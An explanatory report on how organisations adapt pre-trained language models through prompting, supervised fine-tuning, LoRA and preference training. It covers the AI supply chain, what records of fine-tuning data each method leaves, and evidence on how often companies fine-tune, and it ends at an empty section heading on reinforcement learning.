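# Fine-tuning and prompting of pre-trained AI models, and the missing record of fine-tuning data

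## What does it mean to adapt a pre-trained model?

A pre-trained model is an AI model that an organisation has already trained, at great expense, on a very large and general body of text, images or other data. Adapting it means getting it to do a particular job without repeating that training. One way is to train it further on a smaller set of examples, which changes the model itself. Another is to leave the model as it is and change only its input, by writing instructions, pasting in a few worked examples or attaching documents. Customer-service chatbots and coding assistants use some mixture of these methods.

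Language models are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm repeatedly measures the error in the network's output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The result is a file of numbers. The file doesn't list the texts used in training, so anyone who wants to know what a model learned from depends on records that the model's makers kept separately.

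The first and broadest round of training is pre-training, which produces a base model. The model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, usually by guessing the next word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this takes billions or trillions of examples, weeks or months of computing, and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

A base model writes fluently but is bad at doing what people ask, because it treats a request as text to continue. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) shows this with GPT-3, the company's large model of 2020. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 responded with a list of similar requests, including ones to explain gravity, the big bang and evolution. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained that the model was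 "trying to guess a pattern", as though the request were text on a random webpage.

Post-training is everything the original developer does next to make the base model usable. It includes training on demonstrations of good answers and on records of which answers people preferred, as well as reinforcement learning, in which a score rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Fine-tuning is a looser term for any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, no matter who does it. A lab fine-tunes a model during post-training, and a hospital that later trains the same model on its own notes is also fine-tuning it.

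### One task, done several ways

Suppose a bank receives a few thousand complaints a week and wants to send each one to the right team (cards, mortgages, fraud or branches). Before about 2018, the bank's engineers would probably have gathered as many labelled complaints as they could and trained a classifier from scratch. Now they can adapt a pre-trained model instead.

The way to adapt a model that takes the least work is to give it an instruction. The engineers write a system prompt, which is standing text placed before each user's input, telling the model to read the complaint, choose one of the four teams listed, and reply with only the team's name. The model's weights don't change. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, calls an instruction without examples the "zero-shot" setting.

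If the model keeps confusing fraud with ordinary card disputes, the engineers can add twenty old complaints to the prompt, each followed by the right answer. This is called few-shot prompting. The model follows the pattern in the examples, and its weights still don't change. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in GPT-3's input. The engineers have to include the examples again with every new complaint.

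Fine-tuning uses examples to change the model's weights instead of including them in the prompt. The bank takes, say, 5,000 past complaints, each labelled with the team that ended up handling it, and trains the model further on them. Afterwards, the prompt needs to contain only the new complaint. The result is either a new model or the original plus a small add-on file that holds the changes, usually made with a technique called LoRA. A hosted service handles most of this process. *Supervised fine-tuning* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the customer uploads a file, picks a model and gets back a private identifier for its own version. OpenAI's documentation sets a minimum of 10 examples and suggests starting with about 50. In 2020, Brown and colleagues gave the typical figure as thousands to hundreds of thousands. The drop probably reflects how much the original developer has already trained the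 model to do.

None of this helps if the model lacks a fact. For example, if the bank launched a new savings account last month, the model may have been trained before any text about it existed. With retrieval, a search program looks up the bank's current product list, or the five most similar past complaints, and inserts what it finds into the input before the model runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both access to databases of recent facts and continual fine-tuning as ways to keep a model up to date without pre-training it again.

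Real products combine these methods. The bank might fine-tune the model to route complaints, use a system prompt to set the answer's format, and retrieve product terms as needed. If the system then starts sending fraud reports to the mortgage team, the fault could lie in the original weights, the 5,000 complaints used for fine-tuning, the system prompt or the retrieval step. The bank can find out which only if someone has kept a record of each.

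### How adaptation displaced training from scratch

Fine-tuning became common in computer vision before it did in text processing. By 2018, engineers rarely trained an applied image model from scratch. They usually fine-tuned a network already trained on a large public set of labelled photographs. *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) attributed the lag in text to technique: language models overfitted small datasets, and careless fine-tuning erased what they had learned in pre-training.

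Their remedy, ULMFiT, had three steps. They pre-trained a language model on 28,595 Wikipedia articles, trained it further on text from the target task, and then trained a classifier on labelled examples. In the last step, they began adjusting the layers one at a time so that the model would not lose what it had already learned. On a dataset of film reviews, ULMFiT with 100 labelled examples performed as well as a model trained from scratch on ten times as many. When it also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched training from scratch on a hundred times as many. An organisation with only a small set of labelled complaints could therefore build a classifier that would otherwise be infeasible.

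Google's BERT followed in October 2018. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pre-trained it on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, mainly by masking words and having the model fill them in. They then fine-tuned all the weights separately for each of 11 language tasks and set a new record on every one. Starting from the pre-trained model, each result took at most an hour to reproduce on a single cloud processor. But each task still needed its own labelled dataset, with between about 2,500 and 392,000 examples in the main benchmark, and produced a separate model.

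GPT-3 raised the possibility of adapting a model with almost no labelled data. Brown and colleagues tested it on more than two dozen datasets without updating its weights. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, it scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last score was the best so far among models that could not look anything up, including fine-tuned ones. GPT-3 did poorly on other tasks, including tests of whether one sentence follows from another and some reading-comprehension sets. Prompting could therefore rival fine-tuning on some tasks, but nobody could predict which ones.

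A year later, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), written by more than 100 people at Stanford University, gave these models their collective name. It defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The group chose the word "foundation" because such a model is incomplete in itself. By then almost every leading language model was adapted from one of a few, such as BERT or T5, and the group worried that a defect in a shared model would spread to every model adapted from it, just as an improvement would. They also noted that "adaptation" has a wider meaning in deployment than in research. A researcher adapts a model by making a new one for some task, whereas a company builds a whole system around it, with rules, filters and checks. A bad model may be tolerable if these precautions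 are good.

The last piece was instruction-following. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to help fine-tune GPT-3:

- The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations (about 13,000 training prompts).
- The contractors ranked alternative answers from the model, and the team trained a second model to predict the rankings (33,000 prompts).
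- The second model's predictions then served as the reward in reinforcement learning (31,000 prompts, with no human labels).

Human judges preferred the answers of the resulting InstructGPT model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying developers in January 2022, and said the added training used less than 2% as much computing and data as pre-training.

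That changed the model everyone downstream starts from. A company that fine-tuned BERT in 2019 began with a model that had learned to fill in missing words in text from books and an encyclopaedia. By 2022, 40 contractors and a research team had already shaped OpenAI's default model, using examples that companies building on it could not inspect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains in capability came mostly from bigger models and more pre-training, but recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use.

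### The chain of actors

Bommasani and colleagues observed that a different organisation could carry out each stage between creating data and deploying a product. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) has since used more than 13,000 public documents to trace the links between about 9,700 organisations. The chain for the complaints sorter might look like this.

| Actor | In the bank's case | What it can normally see | What it normally cannot see |
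|---|---|---|---|
| Data contractor | A firm whose workers write and rank answers | The items its own workers handle | The rest of the training data; the eventual uses |
| Original developer | The lab that pre-trained the model | Its own training data and tests | Most downstream uses; anything done to a downloaded copy |
| Downstream developer | A software company that builds the sorter | Its own dataset, prompts and code | The lab's training data; any instructions the lab adds |
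| Host | A cloud company that runs the model | Files and traffic on its machines, as far as contracts allow | How anyone chose or labelled the examples |
| Deployer | The bank | Its complaints and the sorter's results | Much of what its suppliers did |
| User | A clerk in the complaints department | The input and the answer | Nearly everything else |

Beyond the clerk stands the customer whose complaint went to the wrong desk, and who may not know that a model was involved.

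The table simplifies the industry. Cen and colleagues treat the supply chain as a network because one organisation often holds several roles (OpenAI is a research lab, a model supplier and the operator of a chatbot) and because data also flow back upstream. In an early example of this upstream flow, most of InstructGPT's training prompts came from people trying out earlier versions on OpenAI's website, who saw a recurring notice that the company might train on what they typed. Cen and colleagues also warn that public documents omit private deals, so their account of the network is incomplete.

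Knowledge in this chain sits in the wrong places. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that original developers understand the limits of their models and do not know how others will use them. The firms in the middle, which customise the model for the setting where harm would occur, are often smaller and less technically able. Professional users understand their own use best and may never hear of a weakness that somebody found further up. (Reed and colleagues call the firm in the middle the "deployer". In the EU's AI Act that word means the organisation that puts the system to use, in this case the bank.)

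*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes prompts as built in layers. The original developer's system prompt comes first, then the deploying company's instructions, then the user's message, and most parties can read only their own contribution. To test whether the layers matter, the researchers told six commercial models that their audience belonged to one of 50 demographic groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. All six produced more biased descriptions of people when this information was in the system prompt. The test is fairly narrow, but it shows that an unseen layer can alter the output in ways its author never intended.

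In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit on how far along the chain any one actor can see. Recruitment software is one example. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes hiring tools whose training data, underlying model, fine-tuning and platform come from different firms. An employer that suspects bias in such a tool has to ask four suppliers, and each may truthfully answer that its own part tested well.

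### Two datasets with one name

In a chain like this, "fine-tuning data" can mean post-training data, which the original developer used to turn its base model into a product, or downstream fine-tuning data, which another organisation later used on a model it did not create. InstructGPT's demonstrations and rankings are the first kind, and the bank's 5,000 complaints are the second. Ordinary usage does not distinguish the two consistently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a single row for "post-training and fine-tuning" in its table of development stages, and its example, further training on a large collection of radiological images, could describe the work of a lab or a hospital.

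The original developer holds the post-training data. Its customers, its rivals, the public and regulators who have not demanded the data cannot see them. Competition is the obvious motive, since these data are part of what makes one lab's model better than another's. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten original developers on what they disclosed. They averaged 20% on questions about data and 17% on questions about the labour behind the data. Those scores are three years old and cover only the companies at the top of the chain, not those further down, such as the bank.

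The bank or its software supplier holds the downstream fine-tuning data, and even the model's original developer may not know what they contain. If the bank downloaded an open-weight model and trained it on its own machines, the developer cannot see the dataset. If the bank used a hosted service, the file passed through the host's computers, but the host does not learn from it where the labels came from. The motive for secrecy is also different, because the complaints contain names, account numbers and stories of fraud, and the bank owes its customers confidentiality whether or not any competitor is interested.

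Distillation blurs the distinction between the lab's data and the downstream developer's, because the developer's dataset may consist entirely of text that another company's model generated. Most cases are clearer, and in those a finding about one dataset does not carry over to the other. If the lab published every demonstration its contractors wrote, the customer with the misrouted fraud report would still learn nothing about the bank's 5,000 complaints. The bank could keep a complete private record of those complaints and still be unable to explain a behavior the model had before the bank bought it.

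## How do organisations build on pre-trained models today?

A record of the bank's 5,000 complaints matters only if organisations train models on data of that kind. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) treats fine-tuning as the second stage in making an AI product, "typically performed by downstream firms". In its account, a firm uploads a cleaned dataset to the provider, pays a fee for the training, and then pays again to use the resulting model. As evidence that this is worthwhile, the paper cites, second-hand, a report by the consultancy PwC that found a 37% gain in accuracy. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show how many firms fine-tune models, only how well fine-tuning works.

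How organisations build on pre-trained models differs between products built on closed models, which customers can reach only through someone else's servers, products built on open-weight models, and the adapted models that people publish on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open weights. Closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, according to an estimate by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue cited in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025).

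### Most products on closed models rely on prompting

In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues studied agents, which are systems where a language model uses software tools to work through a task in several steps. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes each. They also ran a 47-question survey of people who build agents. Of the 306 respondents, 86 had a system in production or in a pilot. As far as the researchers know, nobody had previously collected technical data on how organisations build the agents they run, which helps explain why better numbers are scarce.

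Of the 20 teams interviewed, 17 used closed models and 14 used models off the shelf, without changing the weights. Five used supervised fine-tuning, or training on examples of the right answer. Two of the five did so consistently, and the other three only for some business clients, where training data was available and the cost was justified. Four of the five also ran untuned models in the same product. One team, working on scientific discovery, used a model trained by reinforcement learning.

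The "70%" in the paper's abstract is the 14 out of 20 from the interviews, but it appears next to percentages from the survey, so a reader could easily take it for a finding about 86 systems. Even in a random sample of 20, this result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about half to 85%, and this sample wasn't random, because the researchers began with teams in their own professional network and worked outwards. They warn against reading the figures as fixed estimates of prevalence. The study also covers only agents, and fine-tuning may well be more common in simpler systems like the complaints sorter, which has one narrow task and a ready supply of labelled examples.

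Two teams said they did not fine-tune because existing models already did what they needed. Others said that fine-tuning takes a lot of work, and that they have to repeat it whenever the provider releases a new model. A new model can also mean rewriting prompts, though this usually takes much less work than retraining. At least one team kept older models running because newer ones broke a system it had built around the older models' behavior.

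Some teams fine-tuned models instead because they needed fast responses or had heavy workloads. Three of the four systems with firm limits on response time used fine-tuning. Another team fine-tuned an open-weight model for infrastructure maintenance because its workload was heavy and the company already owned the chips to run the model.

Most of the prompting is manual. Among the surveyed teams with deployed agents, 34% wrote fixed prompts by hand and 45% drafted them by hand with help from a model. Only 9% used software that searches for better prompts automatically. Just over half of the prompts were shorter than 500 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), though a few were longer than 10,000. Of the agents, 69% also retrieve confidential data.

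For most of these systems, there is no downstream fine-tuning dataset to document. The organisation adds a prompt and whatever documents the system retrieves when it answers. Someone investigating a bad answer would need to know which version of the prompt was in use that day and which documents the system retrieved.

### OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service

One of the simplest ways to fine-tune a closed model is also disappearing. On May 7, 2026 OpenAI told developers that it was winding down its hosted fine-tuning service, which it calls self-serve fine-tuning. It is closing the service in stages:

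- Since May 7, 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there have been unable to start.
- Since July 2, 2026, the same has applied to organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- From January 6, 2027, even active customers will be unable to create new training jobs.

Customers can keep using the models they have already tuned until OpenAI shuts down the base model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027, eight days after the last training jobs. It announced those shutdowns on October 14, three months ahead, although its stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months.

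Suppose the bank had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini to sort its complaints. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but after January 6 the bank can't use the self-serve platform to train it. The bank can't move its tuned model elsewhere either. It can try to get the same results by prompting the new model, or it can use its 5,000 complaints to fine-tune a model through another company's service or an open-weight model.

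The shutdown also makes past decisions harder to investigate. After January 14 the bank can no longer run test complaints through the old sorter on the standard service, though OpenAI offers some developers dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running. If a customer complains in 2028 about a decision from 2026, the bank will probably have to rely on its training file and logs, if it kept them. OpenAI is also retiring the feature that stored customers' reusable prompts, which ends on November 30, 2026. It has told customers to move the prompts into their own code, so they will have to keep that part of the record themselves.

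Despite OpenAI's exit, organisations can still fine-tune some closed models. Amazon's Nova Forge gives customers saved versions of Amazon's Nova models and manages the training for them. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes how the discussion site Reddit used Nova Forge to build a model for moderating posts. Reddit says the model misses fewer threats than before and replaces several separate models. Still, OpenAI is giving up the arrangement that *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* takes as standard.

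### Some companies are retraining open-weight models

Users of closed models have increasingly chosen prompting over fine-tuning, but several companies have moved towards much deeper changes to open-weight models. The best-documented case is Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the Reuters news agency and sells an AI assistant for lawyers called CoCounsel. Lorica, who interviewed the company's chief technology officer, Joel Hron, reports that it first tried commercial models and fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning. The models got better at the tasks they were tuned for but worse at others.

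In August 2026 the company launched its own model, Thomson. It built Thomson from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to the technical report, *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026). Alibaba had already taught the model to follow instructions, so Thomson Reuters inherited Alibaba's post-training as well as its pre-training.

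The team first changed the model's values. Working with Imperial College London, they compared the network's internal activity on politically sensitive and neutral prompts, found the direction in which the two differed, and edited the weights to suppress it. They then trained the model on pairs of answers, marking which answer in each pair better fitted a public statement of principles, and called the result Snowdon. On the company's test of political neutrality, Qwen scored 51.5%, Snowdon 85.3% and the finished Thomson model 97.3%.

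The next stage was to add knowledge. The team and the data company DatologyAI selected and generated a mixture of 200 billion tokens from a pool of more than 19 trillion. About a third was the company's own documents, a third was synthetic text that a model had written from those documents, and a third was general material to stop the model losing what it had already learned. The model still lost a good deal, but the team recovered most of it by blending the new weights with the weights from before this stage. A dataset of 200 billion tokens is small by the standards of modern pre-training, but it is dozens of times larger than the one Google used to pre-train BERT in 2018.

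Finally, they trained the model on preferences and then with reinforcement learning, partly in a simulated research system with search tools. They skipped a separate supervised fine-tuning stage because it tended to damage the model's general abilities. According to Kardos-Nyheim (2026), in *How we built Thomson*, senior lawyers spent months writing checklists of what a correct answer must contain, and qualified lawyers spent thousands of hours choosing between the model's answers.

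Thomson Reuters' last training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000. That was roughly 1% of the cost of the whole effort, which came to about $40 million including staff, experts, computing and outside partners. The technical team never exceeded three dozen people. Chen and colleagues argue that a wide range of institutions could follow the same path. That seems optimistic, because few organisations have resources similar to those of Thomson Reuters, which by Lorica's account had more than 3,000 legal and tax experts, trillions of tokens of its own content and a mature set of search products.

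The gains look real, though the company measured them itself. Thomson averaged 78.5% on the company's benchmarks, against 73.0% for the Qwen model it started from and 79.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, the best closed model in the comparison. Thomson's coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%. In a blind comparison of more than 3,000 conversations, experts preferred Thomson to five systems built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But Thomson had access to the company's legal databases and news feed, while the others had the open web, so it is unclear how much of the preference came from training and how much from better retrieval.

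Even at Thomson Reuters, the custom model, Thomson, handles only about 5 to 10 percent of inference (running a model to produce answers) in CoCounsel, Hron told Lorica. It mainly reviews large batches of documents, such as the contracts that lawyers check before a merger. CoCounsel uses Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's models and some smaller ones for the rest. According to SiliconANGLE, Thomson is the default in the document-review feature, but a law firm's administrators can pick another model.

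Each document describes Thomson's lineage differently. The launch announcement by Thomson Reuters (2026) mentions only "a strong open-source foundation". Kardos-Nyheim names Imperial's Snowdon as the base model but omits the Qwen model beneath it. *Thomson Reuters built its own AI model on Alibaba's Qwen* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hron identified Qwen, and the technical report gives the exact version. The lineage can't be traced further because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, they have no control over the data Alibaba used.

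Other companies have done something similar, at widely varying scales. Cisco further trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on cybersecurity text, and the coding company Cursor built its Composer model on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. C3 AI, which sells business software, uses a private programming system in its products that hardly appears in public text. By Lorica's account, models that relied only on retrieving the documentation passed 11% of the company's coding tests. Adding agents and tools raised that to about 60%, but each response took around two minutes, so C3 AI trained its own model.

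A company can now fine-tune a model without owning any AI chips. Tinker, a service that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, lets customers fine-tune open-weight models over the internet. The customer writes the training program and supplies the data. Tinker provides four basic operations (generating text, calculating how the weights should change, changing them, and saving the result) and runs them on its own machines. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the service started with 14 models, all from the Qwen and Llama families, has since added more than 20, and now offers models with up to a trillion parameters. Thinking Machines Lab promises never to train on customers' data.

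Tinker's first users were AI researchers, and businesses came later. Thinking Machines Lab presents several cases in which customers' models beat the leading general models at a particular task, but it chose these successes for publicity. The company also says that the market for customised models was small before Tinker, which it blames on the lack of a good platform. Its statement that the market was small is more useful evidence than the customer cases, because a company that sells fine-tuning has a reason to exaggerate demand.

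### What people download from Hugging Face

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. To find out how people had made the popular models, they paid annotators to read the documentation for every model that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in any week, 2,875 models in all.

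Supervised fine-tuning was the most common way to derive one model from another. Models made that way received 21% of downloads in this sample, and models made by continued pre-training, the method Thomson Reuters used to add knowledge, received 16%. Another 4% went to quantised models, whose makers had stored the weights less precisely to fit the model on a smaller machine. About 7% of downloads went to models that had been adapted at least twice.

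Those figures cover five years, and the pattern has been changing. Between 2024 and 2025, quantised models rose from 3.8% to 12.2% of downloads, while models fine-tuned with lighter methods such as LoRA rose from 6.5% to 8.8%. Three groups that mostly repackage other people's models, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of downloads in the most recent year. Quantising a model can change its behaviour slightly but usually involves no further training, so many of these derivatives have no fine-tuning dataset.

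Where there is a training dataset, users are increasingly unlikely to be able to see it. Up to 2022, 79.3% of downloads went to models whose makers had named their training data and used public datasets. By 2025, that share had fallen to 39.8%. For a derived model, the annotators considered only the data used to derive it. A fine-tuned version of BERT therefore counted as disclosing nothing if its maker didn't describe the new examples, even though BERT's own training data are public.

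Hugging Face data is a poor guide to how businesses use models. In 2025, models that generate images received 23.0% of downloads, compared with 20.3% for models that generate text, and hobbyists make many of the popular adaptations to produce a particular artistic style. Much of the download traffic is also automatic. For example, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, downloads a small, old model, OPT-125M, during routine testing, so that model's count keeps rising although hardly anyone uses it. Longpre and colleagues partly corrected for this by ignoring models more than a year old in some analyses, but they still regard downloads as a proxy for use at best.

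### Why the counts disagree

Organisations that build products on closed models adapt them mainly by prompting, without changing the model itself, at least for the agents that Pan and colleagues studied. Closed models also account for most use, so fine-tuning is probably not the main route to deployment overall.

The evidence doesn't settle how common fine-tuning is among products built on open-weight models. The well-known cases all involve heavy retraining, but that is why people write about them. Nobody seems to have counted the companies that download an open-weight model and only prompt it, and there could be many. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed chose open weights to save money on heavy workloads or to satisfy rules against sharing sensitive data, neither of which requires training.

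Supervised fine-tuning is the most common way to derive a model on Hugging Face, and quantisation is growing fastest. But a count of derived models can't show whether prompting is rare, because prompting doesn't produce a new model. Counting models also gives a discarded experiment the same weight as a product with millions of users. Of the 1.88 million models on the site, the 851,000 that Longpre and colleagues kept accounted for 97.6% of downloads, leaving 2.4% for the other million or so.

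Download counts, by contrast, can understate business use, because a company may download a model once and then run it a billion times on its own servers. A survey of companies would count Thomson Reuters as a fine-tuner, even though its model, Thomson, does at most a tenth of the work in CoCounsel. The company has released only a small version of Thomson on Hugging Face, for academic and non-commercial use, so the download count will reflect researchers' interest and not use by lawyers.

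## How do fine-tuning and few-shot prompting work, and what record does each leave?

Adapting a model by prompting leaves an organisation with a piece of text, while fine-tuning leaves it with a file of numbers and whatever else it chose to keep. The records it could keep depend on the training method, and some methods never produce a fixed dataset.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, each training record pairs an input with the answer the model should give. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a guide for its cloud customers, includes a sample record. It has a system prompt telling the model to summarise medical research, a user's message containing an article, and the summary the model should produce. In the bank's records, the user's message would be a complaint and the answer a single word, such as "fraud".

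A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Training measures how much probability the model gave to the right answer. If x is the input and the answer consists of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, then:

loss = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

P(y₂ | x, y₁) is the probability the model gives to the answer's second token, given the input and the answer's first token, and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose "fraud" is one token and the model gives it a probability of 0.2. The loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

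To reduce the loss, the training program adjusts every weight slightly:

new weight = old weight − η × g

Here g is the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training (Lambert, 2025), puts the usual learning rate for fine-tuning at a tenth to a hundredth of the rate for pre-training. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the rate was 0.0003 in pre-training and 0.00001 in fine-tuning. Small steps help the model keep what it learned in pre-training. The program typically goes through the dataset one to four times, according to Rijo.

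The loss covers only the answer, so training doesn't teach the model to write complaints, although the model reads the complaint and it affects the probability of "fraud". In longer conversations, developers choose whether to train on every reply or only the last one. The same file can therefore train a model in different ways, so a complete record must include the training settings as well as the examples.

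A hosted service creates some of this record automatically. OpenAI's service keeps a job record that lists the base model and the training file's ID, and it produces a results file with measurements from the run. The job record doesn't contain the examples, so the ID is of little use if the bank has deleted its training file. OpenAI gives "ft:gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14:openai:custom-model-name:7p4lURel" as an example of a tuned model's name. An investigator could learn the base model and the customer's chosen label from the name, but nothing about the data.

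If the bank kept the file, someone could read all 5,000 complaints a year later. It would be harder to prove that those complaints produced that model. Someone could test this by repeating the training and comparing the results. According to Microsoft's developer reference page *create fine tuning job*, customers can set a seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a run, but two runs with the same seed and settings may still occasionally differ.

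Repeating a training run is hard even when the developer is unusually open. For *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), researchers retrained a version of OLMo 2 using a specific version of Ai2's published code, and checked their settings against Ai2's public log of its own run. They averaged the loss where Ai2 had summed it, and they had to start from a different model because Ai2 hadn't released the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that its run started from.

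### LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each tuned model is as big as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *LoRA* that this meant 350 gigabytes per task for GPT-3. Their method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of numbers alongside them. It can use the same loss as ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

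W′ = W + BA

B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying them gives a table the same size as W, so the two can be added. Training adjusts only the numbers in B and A. Each has 65,536, and the total of 131,072 is 0.78% of the number in W. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general formula for this total as the rank (here 16) times the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs. B starts out filled with zeros, so before training BA is zero and adding it to W doesn't change the model's behavior.

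The saving comes from limiting what training can change. Every column of BA is a weighted sum of the 16 columns of B, so training can't make many of the possible changes to W. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a task needs only fairly simple changes, and in their GPT-3 tests a rank of one or two was enough. That doesn't hold for every job. Thomson Reuters turned to much heavier training after its LoRA models got worse at other tasks.

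LoRA with a rank of 4, applied to two matrices in each layer of GPT-3, shrank the file for a new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A company could store 100 customised versions in about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Training also needed much less memory. A later version, QLoRA, also compresses the frozen weights, and by 2023 it could fine-tune a model with 65 billion parameters on one graphics card. An organisation can now do all the fine-tuning on its own machine, in which case no host has a record of the job.

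LoRA leaves a small adapter file containing B and A. While that file is separate, an investigator can see which matrices someone changed, and can run the same complaint with and without the adapter to find out whether fine-tuning caused an error. But engineers often merge the adapter by calculating W + BA once and storing the result, because the merged model runs faster. The merged file has the same layout as the original. An investigator who has the original weights can subtract them to recover the change, apart from rounding errors. An investigator without them can't tell which part of each number came from fine-tuning. Neither the adapter file nor the merged file contains the training examples.

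### Preference training

Some tasks have no single right answer. If the bank wants a model to draft replies to complaints, its staff may struggle to write the ideal reply but find it easy to pick the better of two drafts. In preference training, each record contains a prompt, the answer a judge preferred and the answer the judge rejected.

To learn from these choices, developers usually assume that each answer has a hidden score, called a reward. The Bradley-Terry model turns two rewards into the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B:

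chance that A beats B = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

r(A) and r(B) are the rewards, e is about 2.718, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If draft A has a reward of 2.0 and draft B has 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and the chance that A wins is 0.73. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same result, since only the difference matters.

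The older method, used for InstructGPT, trains a separate reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number as an answer's score. The loss is −log of the probability the reward model gave to the judge's actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the bank's staff chose draft A and 1.31 if they chose draft B, so a choice the model rated less likely leads to a bigger correction. Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train the main model. A penalty keeps the main model close to its starting version, because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those in its own training data. A number called β sets the penalty's strength.

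Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their argument starts from a known result about which model strikes the best balance between reward and penalty:

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

P₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives to answer y for prompt x, P(y | x) is the probability under the ideal trained model, and r(x, y) is the reward. Z(x) is whatever total makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating Z(x) would mean adding up terms for every possible answer, which isn't practical. But the equation can be rearranged to give the reward:

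r(x, y) = β log [P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels out:

chance that A beats B = σ(β log [P(A | x) / P₀(A | x)] − β log [P(B | x) / P₀(B | x)])

Everything left in the formula is a probability that one of the two language models can calculate. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, adjusts the model being trained until the formula predicts the judges' choices well. It uses the same data as before, but without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

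If β is 0.1, matching the earlier reward difference of 1.0 means making draft A about 22,000 times more likely, relative to draft B, than it was under the starting model. If A is 200 tokens long, this requires raising the probability of each token by only about 5%.

Lambert explains that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, and lowers the rejected one more. The lost probability shifts to other answers, possibly ones that appear nowhere in the dataset. Someone could therefore read every pair and still not know which answers the model has become more likely to write.

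The record of a DPO run is the file of pairs, the value of β and the starting model. The pairs show which draft won but not why, unless the bank also kept the instructions it gave to the judges. The older method also produces a reward model, which an investigator could later run on new drafts to see what training had encouraged. DPO produces no separate reward model, but an investigator can rearrange the formula to calculate the rewards that the tuned model implies. This requires both the tuned model and the starting model.

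### Reinforcement learning with a grader

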